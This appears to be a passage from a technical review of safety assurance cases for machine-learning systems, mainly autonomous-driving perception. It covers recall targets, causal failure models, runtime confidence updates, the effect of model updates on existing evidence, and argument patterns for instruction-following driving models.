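The last column allows for errors in the test labels. Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a dangerous failure, which is the worst case. If the case relies on tests alone, one wrong label in a thousand means the model must have fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. Checking the labels may therefore be a cheaper way to strengthen the case than improving the model.

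Under the equation, even a component that never failed in a test would miss the target if more than 0.2% of uses were out of scope and the car detected none of them. Out-of-scope use may also grow as signs and streets change, so a developer who shows that T is 0.15% can rely on the result only until O reaches about 0.05%.

The calculation still has two weaknesses. It ignores unnecessary warnings, so a component that flagged almost every image would easily meet the target but be useless. Also, O usually depends on expert judgement, so the test result's statistical confidence level of 99.99% does not apply to it. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence, but checking a figure like 0.05% would take years of fleet data.

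Kläs and colleagues recommend, as a last line of defence, the newer methods that try to recognise unfamiliar images, but they leave these methods out of the calculation. Developers can measure how often such a method raises a false alarm, but they cannot measure how many unfamiliar images it catches because they have no representative sample of them.

### Causes of failure and kinds of evidence

That equation has no separate term for robustness tests or balanced training data. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces a failure back to its causes to explain how such evidence can still support the argument.

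If the training data contain few people in wheelchairs, the model may have a weakness that stays hidden until a wheelchair user crosses the road. This encounter is the triggering condition, which turns the weakness into a missed detection. The missed detection becomes a safety failure only if later processing, such as a comparison with radar, does not correct it. Developers can intervene at any point in this chain, and Burton sorts the evidence by the point of intervention.

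| Category of evidence | Example for pedestrian detection |
|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Share of test sequences in which the system fails to locate a pedestrian well enough to avoid a collision |
| Weaknesses in the model | Whether misses come in runs, or follow from small changes to the image |
| Measures during operation | Share of misses that a comparison with other sensors catches |
| Measures during design | How well the training data cover the operational design domain |

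For each weakness, developers set a target for the measured property and, where possible, for the share of errors that the system catches in operation. If the system meets all the targets, they infer that its overall failure rate is acceptable. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

A general benchmark score makes poor evidence because some errors are more dangerous than others. Later processing can often filter out occasional false alarms, but it is less able to recover a pedestrian the model never detected. A model with more false alarms and fewer misses may therefore be safer than one with a better overall score, such as area under the curve. Burton also points out that developers must show that a measured property correlates with dangerous failures. For instance, a model may be robust to tiny changes in individual pixels and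 still miss a wheelchair user.

Burton's causal model helps developers notice missing evidence, but not decide how much weight to give each item. Burton thinks this problem is general, because safety engineers have described the structure of assurance cases but have not given detailed criteria for the evidence, and machine learning researchers have optimised separate properties without showing that the result would be safe enough.

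### How much a metric contributes to a claim

Herd and Burton's conservative estimates of recall address part of this problem by allowing for uncertainty in the measurement and in the model's calibration. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) place such an estimate in a safety argument and revise it while the system operates. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites.

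In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. In subjective logic, which CUBICS also uses to represent uncertain beliefs, these counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty because they may not know enough about the quality of the data set. This reduces the metric's contribution to the claim by an amount that is a matter of judgement.

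A belief of 0.956 describes how often the detector finds a cone, not the probability that the detector is good enough. If the cones are treated as independent and all recalls as equally likely beforehand, the same counts would make it about 93% probable that the detector meets a required recall of 0.95, but less than 0.1% probable that it meets one of 0.97. How much a metric supports a safety claim therefore depends on the required threshold as well as the measured value.

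### Revising confidence after deployment

Herd and Heinemann attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims in an assurance case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines SPIs as metrics with thresholds that test a claim. Some SPIs record outcomes such as accidents, and others give early warning. For the cone detector, a frame violates the SPI if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

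The method counts violations in windows of ten frames and combines each count with the existing belief. Confidence rises slowly after windows without violations but drops at once after a violation, by more than the usual rules of probability require.

Suppose two of the next ten frames are violations. If developers only added eight successes and two failures to the test counts, belief would barely fall, from 0.9558 to 0.9551. Under the new rule, they also move a share of the belief to disbelief. If that share equals the window's disbelief of 2/12, belief drops to about 0.80. A fleet operator would notice this drop and could respond by restricting the cars or adding human supervision.

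Herd and Heinemann accept that the result no longer has a simple meaning as a probability because they want a prompt reaction to danger. The result works better as an alarm than as an estimate of how safe the detector is.

More seriously, the published rule for counting successes counts a frame with no cones as a success. At ten frames a second, an hour on a road without construction sites would add 36,000 successes. A frame in which the detector misses two of five cones also counts as a success. If this happened in every frame, recall would fall from 0.96 to 0.60, but confidence in the claim would still rise. Developers could avoid both problems by counting only frames with cones and by matching the threshold to the recall that the safety argument needs.

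The experiments used a simulator, which supplied the true position of every cone. Identifying the cones a detector missed on a real car would require another source of truth. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, and Herd and Heinemann list the correlation between windows as future work.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, had earlier chosen a system property that is easier to compare with the truth. They calculate an assurance measure, the probability that a system has a required property. For the taxiing aircraft from their 2019 work, the property is staying within 2 metres of the centreline.

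The aircraft can stray too far from the centreline even if the neural network estimates its offset accurately, because the controller must also respond well when steering it. Asaadi and colleagues therefore built a probabilistic model of the whole system, which uses the current image, the network's estimates and earlier positions to predict the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead. If there is at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is 2 metres or more off the centreline, the required property no longer counts as satisfied, and the system can slow down or stop.

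They compared this model with the network's own estimates in simulated conditions that neither had encountered during development.

| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Excessive offsets recognised by the network | Excessive offsets recognised by the system model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and clear afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% |
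| Clear mornings and clear afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% |

In the overcast test, the network recognised almost none of the cases where the aircraft was too far from the centreline. The system model recognised nearly all of them, but it also wrongly flagged 20% of acceptable positions. The 30% threshold is an engineering judgement about how to balance runway safety against unnecessary stops. These results make the measure more credible as a warning, though they come from a simulator and one type of aircraft.

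### What a model update does to old evidence

Both methods assume that new observations come from the same system as the old ones. After an update, the test results in the assurance case describe a model that is no longer in the vehicle. The hazard analysis and the requirements may still hold if nothing else has changed. Developers can also test the new model on the old verification data, but if they studied the model's failures on that data to correct them, the verification is no longer independent.

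*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes a pattern for systems that change continuously. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. Developers support this claim with a controlled release procedure, a comparison with the previous version, safety performance indicators (SPIs) that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the release. If another company maintains the model and can change it without notice, the system's owner may not know that the old evidence no longer applies.

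The pattern's example requires no statistically significant degradation compared with the previous version or another system. This requirement is too weak when the test is small. Suppose the old version misses 5 of 500 signs and the new one misses 10 of another 500. The measured miss rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Small losses can also accumulate over many releases if developers compare each version only with the one before it.

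A better approach is a non-inferiority test, in which developers must show that any loss in performance is smaller than a margin they chose beforehand. Lee and colleagues apply this idea in a separate pattern for systems without reliable correct answers. Their example is a tool that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency was 2.8% between the tool and a human and 3.0% between two humans. If these are shares of tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Agreement between reviewers also does not show that either is right.

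A safety case for a car should state whether its threshold limits the new system's error rate or how much that rate may exceed the old system's. The tender case accepts the tool's 2.8% inconsistency because it is below 5%. If 5 percentage points were instead the permitted increase over the human baseline, a tool with almost 8% inconsistency would pass.

Lee and colleagues also describe a pattern for hazards that developers discover only through testing. They argue that safety cases for AI systems have to accommodate capabilities and risks that nobody specified in advance. The older structure still works well for a stop-sign detector with a fixed task, but it is harder to apply to a driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language.

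### Driving models that follow instructions

Yu and colleagues developed two argument patterns for such models. Developers use the first to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second to argue that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless.

The same instruction, such as "overtake", may be reasonable on an empty dual carriageway but fatal in front of an oncoming lorry, so Yu and colleagues divide the argument by driving situation, such as crossing a junction, changing lanes or reversing. They also extend the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a suitable instruction.

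The share of instructions that a model obeys is a misleading performance score, because it counts obeying a dangerous instruction as a success. Developers need to measure, for each situation, the share of dangerous instructions that the car rejects and the share of safe ones that it carries out. They also need people to label which instructions are dangerous in each situation.

Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a camera-only driving model, in the CARLA simulator. They call the approach initial and plan to cover ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions later. For now, the patterns are clearer about which claims developers need to make than about how much evidence would be enough.

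### Bias, circular arguments and doubtful numbers

Developers usually write the safety case for their own system, so they have an interest in its conclusion. Lee and colleagues warn of confirmation bias when engineers explain a failure, and recommend testing competing explanations before accepting one. For example, engineers may blame low sun for missed stop signs and add evening pictures to the training data. If the score then rises, the explanation looks correct, although a dirty lens may have caused the original misses.

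Independent review also helps. Picardi and colleagues want a separate team to collect verification data and look for rare, difficult cases. Reviewers can also write defeaters, specific reasons a claim or piece of evidence might be wrong, and require the developers to answer them.

For SMIRK, representatives of the participating organisations inspected the requirements individually before meeting. They then used the overlap in their findings to estimate how much work remained. For example, if one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 30. They have found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the reviewers search independently, and it does not reveal an assumption they all share. The SMIRK reviewers came from the organisations that wrote the paper, so publishing the whole case for outsiders to examine was a useful extra safeguard.

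An argument can also be circular. Suppose a detector reaches an mAP of 0.91, and its developers then set the requirement at 0.90 and conclude that the detector is safe because it meets the requirement. The argument may look complete, but it only restates the score. Picardi and colleagues guard against this by requiring evidence that the model satisfies requirements derived from the system's hazards, rather than evidence of good performance alone. A reviewer can check for circularity by hiding the test result and asking which score would have been too low, and why. If the safety case doesn't contain the answer, the threshold has no connection to the hazard.

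Numerical estimates of confidence in a whole argument are the most doubtful. Asaadi and colleagues object that earlier methods calculated confidence from the structure of the argument and relied on subjective data, which made the results hard to validate objectively. Herd and Heinemann reply that numbers can at least show where uncertainty enters and how much an observation affects a particular claim, whereas in a purely qualitative argument an observation can only refute the claim or leave it unchanged.

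Both positions are reasonable, but for different uses. A confidence number based on judgement can help a team decide which claim to investigate next. To use it as a probability that the system is safe, developers would have to compare many such numbers with what happened later. Asaadi and colleagues did this on a small scale when they checked predicted offsets against the aircraft's true position.
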